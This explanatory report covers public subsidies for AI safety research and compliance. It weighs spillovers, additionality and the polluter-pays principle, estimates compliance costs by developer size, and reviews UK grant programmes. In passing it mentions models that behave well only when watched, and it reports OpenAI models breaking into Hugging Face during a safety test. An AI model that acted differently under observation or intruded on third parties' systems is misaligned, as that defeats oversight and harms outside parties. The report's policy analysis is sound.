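# Subsidies for AI safety research and compliance costs

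## What would a safety subsidy pay for, and why would the public pay it?

A safety subsidy is any public support, whether cash, tax relief or in-kind help, that lowers what an AI developer pays for safety work. It could cover safety research and compliance costs. Safety research aims to find, understand or reduce the harm that AI models may cause, and includes alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), evaluation and safeguards. Compliance costs are what a developer spends to meet a legal duty and show that it has done so. Governments have long supported comparable spending in other industries, for instance through tax credits for rare-disease research. As of December 2026 there seems to be no large public programme aimed at AI developers' own safety work, so most of the evidence on whether one would help comes from formal economic models, research subsidies in other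 industries and the cost of other regulations.

### Ten million dollars of testing

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, has finished a model and must decide whether to spend another $10 million on testing before release. Some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and bigger tests use ever more computing power. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten million dollars would buy 100 to 200 of them, with nothing left for staff or machines.

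The largest developers can find that sum easily. Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Its agreements with SpaceXAI for computing power will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, $10 million covers a little over two hours. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) says the difficulty at rich developers is how they allocate resources, not whether they can finance the work. In his example, OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team 1 to 2 percent. A subsidy to such a firm has to change where it assigns its next team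 of engineers or cluster of chips.

AI firms have their own reasons to test their models. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that discovering problems late could force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Even with these reasons, firms may still test too little.

Suppose the tests produce a new way to detect when a model behaves well only because it is being watched. If the developer publishes the method, every rival can use it without sharing the cost. Arbel calls this the appropriability problem. The opposite problem is that a developer has a reason to keep the method secret where safety helps to sell a product. A firm can profit from safety it gives away, as Arbel's own favourite example shows, but it would be rash to count on it. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point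 seat belt in 1959 and built a reputation on it. Three years earlier, Ford had offered seat belts for $9 and gained no competitive advantage.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models a similar loss. One provider trains a language model, and several competing firms build products on it. The provider's safety training lowers accident costs for all of them, but the provider recovers only what it can bargain for in access fees. If it charges subscription fees and the downstream firms still do some safety training themselves, then in the model the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The provider's bargaining power is φ, and ρ measures how well its safety data transfer to the other firms' tasks; both lie between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the provider invests a quarter of the profit-maximising amount.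 The model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophic risk.

Third parties also bear much of the harm from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that private firms have less reason to pay to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models, and the damage fell outside the company that ran the test.

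Developers also endanger one another. Anthropic told investors that an incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a backlash against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer therefore bears only part of the harm from its own accidents. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls a version of this the hazard externality. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one developer wipes out all of them, and each of three equal developers counts only a third of the industry's loss from the danger that its own speed adds. The model leaves out losses outside the industry, so the share of the total loss that a developer counts is even smaller. Gan studies speed and holds safety effort fixed, but the loss is divided in the same way when a developer skips a test.

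Safety work also takes time, and competition puts developers under pressure to rush it. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety evaluation of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its lead, and that an internal analysis after launch found the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a formal model of this kind of race, in which developers spend more on speed and less on safety as they face more rivals.

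The developer tests if P > C + D, where P is what testing saves the firm, C is the cost of the tests and D is what the firm loses through delay. The public as a whole gains if P + S + H > C + D, where S is the value of the findings to other developers and H is the harm that the tests spare everyone else. In an invented example, C is $10 million, D is $3 million and P is $8 million, so the developer doesn't test, because it would spend $13 million to save $8 million. If S is $4 million and H is $6 million, the total benefit of testing is $18 million for the same $13 million, and a subsidy of slightly more than $5 million would make testing worthwhile for the developer. If P were $14 million instead, the developer would test without a subsidy, and the same payment would add no safety. Economists call the share of subsidised work that would not have happened otherwise additionality, and in this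 second case it is zero.

A large D causes a different difficulty. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If three extra weeks of testing cost a firm of that size just 1 percent of its sales over those weeks, it would lose about $38 million. A government could then pay the entire $10 million bill and the developer would still release without the tests. (The public loses less from the delay than the firm does, because some customers simply buy from a rival.)

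### Research, safeguards and paperwork

A subsidy can pay for research whose results everyone can use, safeguards on the firm's own products, or the paperwork and audits that a law requires. The $10 million project may include all three. Inventing a new test is research, running it on one's own model and fixing the problems it reveals is a safeguard, and paying an auditor to confirm the result for a regulator is compliance.

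Open research has the best claim on public money. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something that is available to everyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published method for catching deceptive models fits this definition, unlike a filter on one company's chatbot. Exploratory research also has to be paid for before anyone knows whether it works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market probably supplies too little exploratory safety research because of this upfront cost and because the benefits spill over to others, and it treats public grants as essential. The argument is based on economic theory, and the paper leaves open how much future safety research will be exploratory rather than routine improvement.

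Because of spillovers, someone besides the developer should share the cost, but it need not be the taxpayer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading developers collaborate on safety research. The insurance paper suggests that a compulsory insurance scheme could serve as a joint research venture, and Arbel would let inventors of safety methods charge rivals a modest royalty. All three proposals would keep the cost within the industry. But a royalty would make a safety method more expensive to use, when the public would like every developer to use it.

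Public payment for research makes sense only if the results are published. If a developer keeps the findings to itself, the public has helped pay for a private asset. ARI would therefore make publication a condition of its proposed tax credit, with redactions for security, and presents this rule as one concrete way for the credit to serve the public.

The case for subsidizing safeguards is weaker. Filters, monitoring and limits on who may use a model protect the developer's own sales and reputation, so P is larger, and so is the risk of paying for what would have happened anyway. Where a firm still spends too little because others bear the harm, a government can make it liable for more of that harm or set a minimum standard. Liability is limited because a firm cannot lose more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that, but this is a better argument for rules set in advance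 than for payments.

Paperwork and audits have the weakest claim to a subsidy. The law already requires developers to do them, so a subsidy mostly changes who pays. Small developers have a somewhat stronger claim because a fixed reporting cost takes a larger share of their budget, but a law can also exempt them with a size threshold, such as a level of revenue, training compute or staff below which the duty does not apply.

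### The polluter-pays objection

Environmental policy settled on an answer to this kind of request half a century ago. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974), adopted by a group of mostly rich countries, leaves the cost of required pollution control with the polluter. It recommends that governments generally not help through subsidies, tax advantages or other measures. If taxpayers cover the cost of a dangerous product's precautions, the product sells too cheaply, so people buy more of it and more firms find it worth making. A government that pays its own firms' control costs also gives them an advantage over foreign competitors.

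The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1989) extended the principle to accidents, which brings it closer to AI. Under it, the operator of a hazardous installation pays for the reasonable preventive measures that authorities require, and the authorities may charge it fees for detailed inspections and special licensing procedures. Free public testing does the reverse, because the public pays instead of the firm. Neither this text nor the earlier one is legally binding, and this one concerns fixed sites and hazardous substances, so for AI both are analogies. The OECD recorded that by 2001 the principle had grown beyond prevention costs to include compensation, taxes and charges.

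The 1974 text makes an exception for aid to experiments with new pollution-control technology, which are similar to the open safety research that the spillover argument supports subsidizing. Other aid must meet three conditions: it goes only where severe difficulties would otherwise occur, lasts for a transitional period fixed in advance, and does not significantly distort international trade and investment. A developer with $130 billion in hand cannot claim that a testing bill would cause severe difficulties, though a ten-person company facing a new audit requirement perhaps could.

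Supporters of subsidies reply that the polluter-pays principle depends on a government willing to make developers pay. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, argues that the tools that would force American developers to bear their own risks are largely unavailable, because policymakers think they would handicap only American firms. A tax credit avoids that objection. This is a political judgement, and it would be weaker if Congress acted. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also accept part of the polluter-pays idea, since their scheme would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the proceeds on public safety work.

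### Forms of support

The same amount of help can reach a developer in several ways.

- A grant is cash for a stated project, usually awarded before the work begins.
- A tax credit reduces a firm's tax bill by a share of what it spends. A refundable credit also pays out in cash when the firm owes too little tax to use it.
- A voucher is a fixed sum that the holder can spend only on approved services, such as an outside test or audit.
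- Free public testing means that a government laboratory examines the model and sends no bill.
- Compute is time on publicly funded chips, given in place of money.
- A fee waiver releases a firm from a charge for registration, inspection or licensing.
- A prize pays for a result after someone has achieved it, whatever it cost to get there.

ARI proposes a 25 percent credit on a developer's spending above the previous year's level. On the extra $10 million of tests, the credit would be worth $2.5 million, about half of what the developer in the invented example needed. A tax deduction does less, because it lowers taxable profit instead of the tax itself. The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests an additional 50 percent deduction for safety researchers' salaries, which comes to 10.5 cents per dollar at the American federal corporate rate of 21 percent, though its author doubts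 that the idea is promising. Compute and free testing might help more than cash if the government has machines and staff ready, because they can shorten the tests, and delay may cost a large developer more than the testing bill.

### Who would receive it

Frontier developers already have the models, specialists and money, so a subsidy to them is worthwhile only if it changes their priorities. Mid-size developers train their own models, which lag behind the frontier, and have less revenue to cover fixed costs. Some are open-weight developers, which publish the numbers a model has learned in training so that anyone can run and alter it. Every user gets the benefit of their safety training for free, but users can also remove it, and the developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

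Start-ups that adapt other companies' AI models often have to deal with the customer when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's model, these start-ups bear the accident costs, and competition generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Subsidising them raises the total amount of safety training in the model as long as they do some of their own. Once the supplier does so much that the start-ups stop, the subsidy has to go to the supplier to raise the total.

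Outside researchers work at universities, non-profit organisations and testing companies. The spillover argument applies best to those who publish, but they also need access to the models, which a grant does not by itself secure. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers, under usage caps that rule out large evaluations. Developers grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios.

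A developer's wealth is also separate from its country's. A three-person start-up in San Francisco may be unable to afford an audit in one of the richest places in the world, while a state-backed developer in a middle-income country may have billions. Whether a developer needs help depends on its own accounts, while the country's public finances determine whether its government can provide it. The OECD allowed for national differences in 1974, noting that its guiding principles take account of the particular problems of developing countries. But Blomquist and colleagues caution that broad cooperation on AI safety must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and of the states with the most power over them. A poor country's claim to help with its own testing laboratory therefore doesn't entitle a rich developer to have its safety costs paid.

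## What do safety work and compliance cost developers of different sizes?

Whether a developer needs help paying for safety work and compliance depends on how large those costs are relative to its income, and public figures for them are scarce. When California's legislature was considering SB 53, now the state's law on frontier models, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated its cost to the state. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The committee's analysis includes no estimate for developers, although the version of the bill it reviewed would have required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. Estimates of what developers pay come mostly from an advocacy group, a think tank and, in several cases, chatbots.

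### The duties and their prices

American and European rules for frontier developers impose similar requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, lists four duties that appear in all of them. The developer writes a safety framework, which describes the severe harms it looks for and what it will do about them, and publishes it, often with redactions. The developer also assesses each model's dangerous capabilities and takes measures to reduce the risks it finds. Nearly all nine also require developers to protect the weights a model learned in training from theft, and many require them to report serious incidents.

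The deadlines for those reports are short. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours. SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat, according to a California Legislature analysis. Writing the report may take an afternoon, but to meet a 24-hour deadline, a company needs someone available every day who can recognise an incident.

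Legislators disagree most about outside audits. They removed compulsory audits from the final texts of SB 53 and RAISE, so those laws only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois' SB 315, approved in 2026, makes outside audits compulsory.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most useful breakdown by duty. The organisation, which wanted stricter binding rules, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a European Parliament draft that was the most demanding version then under negotiation. For in-house testing, it assumed five extra employees for three months at San Francisco salaries, or €362,500 for a model that took 10^24 calculations to train, with testing lasting a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute. For outside evaluation, it consulted experts, looked at approval costs for cars and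 medical devices, and allowed for a second round in case the model failed the first. It took its figure for documentation and a quality management system (the internal procedures that keep a company to its own rules) from a 2021 European Commission study. The estimates exclude the testing that leading developers already did.

Two other duties have rougher estimates, given in hours. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) recounts that the bureau estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. That is about $33,500 per company at $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage that Rinehart quotes from a California study. Three trade groups told the bureau that its figure was far too low, and the head of a crypto-payments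 company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified answer by the chatbot Claude that a user shared online, gives an estimate of 400 to 600 hours for the safety framework.

| Duty | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | 400–600 hours in the first year | Chatbot's reading of RAISE, in *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* |
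| Testing a model's risks in-house | €362,500–€644,042 per model | Staffing assumptions by The Future Society |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162–€410,201 per model | Interviews and other industries' costs, from The Future Society |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | European Commission study, adapted by The Future Society |
| Regular reports to government | 333 hours a year | Official estimate for a proposed federal rule, reported by Rinehart |

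The Future Society's figures add up to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 calculations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. They include no separate amount for security, which the draft article required, and protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service costs far more than protecting them from a casual thief. The testing figures also look low today. At the prices EquiStamp's head quoted to Axios, the top figure for outside evaluation would buy fewer than ten unpublished software flaws.

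Larger estimates appear in the European debate, but they mostly concern companies other than frontier developers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. These figures are maximums and come from work on AI systems for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that amending the Act would save companies and public authorities across the Union a total of €297 million to €433 million. Some of those savings come from small administrative tasks, which have little in common with a frontier developer's testing. For example, the document proposes dropping a duty to register certain systems in a database, which it prices at €100 (two and a half hours of work at €40 an hour).

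### What frontier developers already spend

Developers also do safety work that no law requires, and outsiders know little about its cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that many frontier developers invest substantially in safety and security, but that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see few of the details. Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* points out that accounting rules don't require a company to list compliance costs separately when they are too small to matter to investors. The company can instead include them in research and development or general administration. At a company with $50 billion in revenue, $100 million of safety work is 0.2 percent of sales.

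Public promises are also a poor guide. According to Arbel, OpenAI's safety team received at most a tenth of the computing power the company had pledged. Staff numbers would be hard to interpret even if companies published them, because the same engineer may do both safety and product work when teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and stop inventing facts.

Running safeguards could cost more than everything in the table. Some filters use a second AI model to read requests or answers and block dangerous ones, and that model needs chips every time somebody uses the product. If filtering took 1 percent of the capacity that Anthropic is buying from SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion a month, it would cost $31 million a month, or $372 million a year. The 1 percent is invented, and the real share may be much higher or lower, but even a tenth of the resulting sum would be more than twenty times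 The Future Society's highest total for a model.

Audits could reveal some of these numbers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors confidential information that may include how a company divides its computing power. They describe four levels of audit. Frontier developers in general would start at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice. The leading companies would soon move to the second, where auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

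Ten specialists spending three months on one company would cost roughly €1.1 million in wages alone, if each earned the salary of about €425,000 a year that The Future Society used for its most expensive testers. That is more than two and a half times the top figure for outside evaluation in the table. The periodic audit would be only part of the cost, because Brundage and colleagues also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. They also worry that an auditor that depends on fees from the companies it examines has a reason to please those companies.

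Until such figures exist, a government that wants to pay for extra safety work has to rely on the developer's own account of what it was spending before.

### Why size matters

Suppose a law costs every developer $2 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.004 percent of its revenue. A company with $500 million would pay 0.4 percent, and one with $10 million would pay 20 percent, which is more than many businesses keep as profit. New York's lawmakers agreed to apply the RAISE Act to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), so a $2 million cost would rarely exceed 0.4 percent of a covered developer's revenue.

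Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked chatbots to estimate the work needed to comply with an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly one full-time employee, which is a tenth of the staff at a ten-person company. By comparison, the average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, according to an economics paper cited in O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*.

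Revenue can understate a developer's resources, because a start-up may have $10 million in sales and $200 million from investors. The Future Society divided its estimates of compliance costs by the investment needed to build the model, which lowered them to between 0.07 and 1.34 percent, a share it called negligible. But the investment figure is high, because it includes the full purchase price of chips that a developer can reuse for its next model. It also includes €41.4 million in wages at every model size, which is half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022. A lean developer that paid €5 million in wages would need about €24 million for a model at 10^24, and the same compliance work would come to 3.4 percent of that.

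A company that can raise €24 million can probably find another €0.8 million, so compliance on this scale looks like a minor burden for developers that train their own large models. The burden would be much heavier for a small firm that adapts someone else's model, if a law gave that firm the same duties.

### Fixed costs and growing costs

A company sets up its safety framework, whistleblower channel and incident-reporting procedure once and then keeps them up to date, but it repeats testing for every model. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer goes through the full risk process before releasing a new model of the most capable kind or significantly updating an old one, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction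 to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that the chapter applies to about 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

A developer pays F + n × e a year, where F is the fixed cost, n is the number of models that year and e is the cost of testing one model. This example sets F at €360,000, assuming that one documentation and quality system serves all of a company's models. Testing a model at 10^26, both in-house and externally, costs €1,054,243 by The Future Society's figures. A large developer with six such models a year and revenue of €50 billion pays about €6.7 million, or 0.013 percent of its revenue. A small developer with a single model at 10^24 and revenue of €10 million pays €0.8 million, or 8 percent.

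Greater capability probably raises costs faster than The Future Society's 2023 rule of thumb, which is a third more testing time for ten times the compute. A model that can find software flaws needs tests that a weaker model doesn't, and it needs stronger security because its weights are worth more to a thief. The rule treats testing as a matter of staff hours and doesn't account for a new kind of danger that needs its own laboratory or experts.

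O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish paperwork from substantive compliance costs, which arise when a company has to change the product itself. They cite nuclear power, where quality requirements account for an estimated 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel, so the added cost grows with the amount of material used. Filters on an AI model similarly add to the computing bill with each extra user, but extra users often bring in revenue too. Substantive costs can therefore be very large in total and still weigh no more heavily on a small company than on a large one.

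Regulators' fees can be the same for every developer or rise with revenue. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a commission proposed in a ballot measure to oversee certain frontier companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, and that fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover this cost. If ten developers split $30 million equally, each would pay $3 million, about twice The Future Society's total estimate for a model at 10^26. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the smallest would pay very little.

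### PerceptIn and the chatbots

PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up founded in California in 2016, had compliance costs of $344,000 per project, against about $150,000 for research and development, according to a Kennedy School Review article. Its authors write from first-hand experience of the company and describe three projects.

In China, where the rules were unclear, the company had to design its own testing plan and spent $25,000 a month simulating road situations, or $300,000 over a year. A European city asked it for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 person-days and $10,000 for dealing with the regulators, and it used 400 person-days and $200,000. In Japan it spent $500,000 over more than two years on promotion and preparation to win officials' confidence. (The three sums average $333,000, slightly less than the article's figure.)

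Very little of this resembles the cost of complying with a frontier AI law. PerceptIn wanted permission to put driverless vehicles on particular streets, and it had to persuade new officials in each place. Much of the Japanese sum was for marketing, and the Chinese expense arose because there was no testing standard to follow. But the European project paid the $500 per person-day it had budgeted, so its whole overrun came from underestimating the amount of work by a factor of twenty. The Future Society's estimate of five people for three months could also understate the work required.

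The article also simulates the accounts of a start-up and a technology giant. When the fixed compliance cost triples, the start-up's operating margin falls from 13 percent to minus 7 percent, while the giant's barely moves. This result depends mostly on the assumptions. Everything else in the simulation stays a constant share of revenue, so the fixed compliance cost must have started at 10 percent of revenue for its tripling to cut the margin by 20 points. The article assumes another 5 percent for variable compliance costs. The simulated start-up was therefore already spending about 15 percent of its revenue on compliance before the increase, and nothing in the PerceptIn case suggests that a developer of AI models spends that much.

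Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined whether officials underestimate compliance work. In the March 2025 article, he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to three rules, and compared their answers with the official hours. Two amend California's consumer privacy law. One of these requires companies to assess the risks of processing personal data, and the other lets consumers opt out of automated decisions. The third is the Bureau of Industry and Security's quarterly reporting rule.

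| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Quarterly report on frontier models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that official projections may be too optimistic. All three chatbots did estimate more hours than the officials for the later years of the California rules, but their first-year estimates were mixed. For the quarterly report, ChatGPT's first-year estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was close to it. More importantly, nobody timed a real compliance officer, so neither the chatbots' estimates nor the official ones can be checked against actual hours. The chatbots could also all be wrong in the same way if they learned from similar documents.

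The official figures can also be wrong. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018 and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart calls all the numbers in the comparison "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a rough check.

Even if the chatbots' answers were perfect, they would reveal little about the cost of frontier compliance. The California privacy law covers as many as 52,326 businesses, and most of them have never trained a model. The quarterly report is a survey that requires no audit. Rinehart's later exercise on RAISE concerns a frontier law, but the chatbots' answers for the years after the first ranged from 280 to 1,600 hours, and lawmakers then removed the outside audit requirement. Estimates of office hours also leave out auditors' fees, computing power for tests and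 the cost of a delayed release.

### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

O'Keefe and Frazier expect much of the office work of compliance to become cheap. Developers are building agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, and much of compliance consists of such tasks. An agent could track changes in the law, draft a transparency report, run standard tests on a new model, probe it for weaknesses and correspond with the regulator. If the duties stay the same, the cost of meeting them falls. The law professor Paul Ohm, whom they cite, expects it to fall almost to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier think more of the work will stay expensive than he does.

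Part of that remainder is work that needs people. Developers still rely heavily on human experts to find out whether a model would help an untrained person make a pathogen, and AI agents can't physically guard a data centre. If a law makes a developer wait six months before distributing a model's weights, better software can't shorten the wait.

A law may also take effect before there is a tool that makes compliance cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", clauses that bring a law into force only once an official finds that a suitable tool exists. In their example, the law concerns models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. The tool must identify such models with error rates of no more than 1 percent, be available to every covered firm on fair terms and cost no more than $10,000 per model. For a developer with $10 million in revenue, $10,000 would be 0.1 percent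 of revenue, compared with 20 percent in the $2 million example. They add that lawmakers might still subsidise the tool's use by smaller developers.

The proposal acknowledges that the harmful capability may arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would take effect too late. It also notes that a malicious developer could use an automated pathogen test as a training signal for the model the test is supposed to catch. Officials would have to predict how much a tool saves the firms that use it, and the price could stay high if there were only one or two approved vendors.

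Automation should help small developers most, because it cuts the fixed costs that are hardest for them to bear. The €360,000 for documentation and quality management is an obvious candidate for automation. Frontier developers would save proportionally less. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever they can, but also to interview staff and be independent of the company, since an audit is meant to spare outsiders from having to trust the developer's own account. Cheaper tests may also lead developers and regulators to run more of them.

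This makes help with paperwork a poor long-term commitment. A government that promised small developers ten years of this help might pay for work that an agent could do for a few hundred dollars. Expert testing and physical security will probably stay expensive for longer.

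## What do governments already pay for?

Most of the clearly documented government spending on AI safety goes to universities, non-profit organisations and state laboratories. Frontier developers appear in the public record mainly as donors. The evidence comes from official documents and news reports, which give the terms of each programme but very few results.

### Grants for outside researchers

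Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced models and pays for research into their risks. Through its first grant scheme, from 2024, it chose 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems such as healthcare, energy grids and financial markets. The scheme started with £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million, and offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Applicants had to be in the UK, but their host organisation could be a university, business, civil society group or part of government, according to *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), which the institute published under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute.

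The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. Its total was £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. This time businesses could not apply. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page says the fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 to academic institutions and non-profits in Britain and abroad, for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This additionality condition is weak because any applicant can claim to meet it and the institute has no easy way to check.

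The institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. The money comes from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, from philanthropies, and from companies including Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcement doesn't divide the rest between public and private funders, so the public share could be anything up to four-fifths.

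The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one in 13, with an average of about £450,000 each. In one project, economists from Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems. Another, at Stanford, tries to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The number of applicants suggests that outside researchers could use more money, although we can't tell from it how many of the rejected projects deserved funding.

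Companies may apply to the Alignment Project, but only some of its funders accept them. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) warns that British subsidy rules may exclude a business that has received more than £315,000 in such grants over three fiscal years. A frontier developer that had never received such grants could therefore still qualify with a funder that accepts companies. However, grants normally stop at £1 million, so the developer would have little reason to apply.

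The terms are generous for a university team. A grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries, software, data and computing, but not lobbying or equipment that will mostly serve later projects. The team keeps the rights to what it invents and gives the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which the project can pass on to others. This makes it harder for a grantee to turn publicly funded research into a private asset. The licence doesn't require the team to publish, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants how they will share or apply their findings.

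The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. If a project fails, the funders can stop paying or ask for part of the money back. The institute reviews a final report to check whether the project delivered what it promised. The first grants date only from February 2026 and most projects should last between six months and two years, so it is too early to judge the research. Even good final reports wouldn't show whether the work would have happened without the grants. DSIT (2025) estimates that each pound of public research spending brings in £2 of private research spending on average, but this covers all kinds of research, and AI safety may differ.

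The programme has also been hard to rely on. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. But the AI Security Institute states on its web page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Research groups have to recruit people before they can use a grant. At a 2025 briefing, one questioner complained that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to hire anyone.

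Two smaller British efforts also pay for outside work. The Laboratory for AI Security Research deals with AI security in general. Sims reports in *Security Matters* that it began with £8.22 million of government money and invites companies to add their own. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme that includes work on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's teams.

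### Public testing

The AI Security Institute also receives more for its own work than it gives away. Its budget was £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year, and DSIT's plans allow £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing operations. Each year's amount is more than twice the Alignment Project's total funding. The institute employs over 100 technical staff. Among other work, it tests leading systems before their release and works with the companies that make them to improve safety and security.

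If developers pay nothing for these tests, they receive a subsidy in kind. A government test that repeats one the developer has already run saves the developer no money, but it gives the public an independent second opinion. Developers may be unable to buy a test that requires classified knowledge, such as how a hostile state attacks computer networks. In both cases, the developer still has to pay to fix any problems the testers find, which could cost far more than the test.

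### The British plan of October 2026

On October 24, 2026, shortly before its annual Budget, the UK government announced a much larger set of payments, which news reports put at about £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million for four security programmes, and its amounts match those in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

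Only £120 million of the £415 million (29 percent) counts as AI safety money. It goes to the AI Security Institute for testing, research and technical standards.

Biosecurity receives £165 million. A new laboratory will use £100 million of it to detect biological threats with the help of AI, and the other £65 million is for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures. The remaining £130 million is for cyber defence. Of this, £70 million goes to a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million to a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to protect British networks. These programmes don't make any AI model safer, but they could limit the damage if somebody used one to design a pathogen or break into a power company. They would be just as useful against a natural epidemic or a human hacker.

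The Treasury does not say how many years the institute's extra £120 million covers. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. If the money covered only one year, the budget would triple and then fall back.

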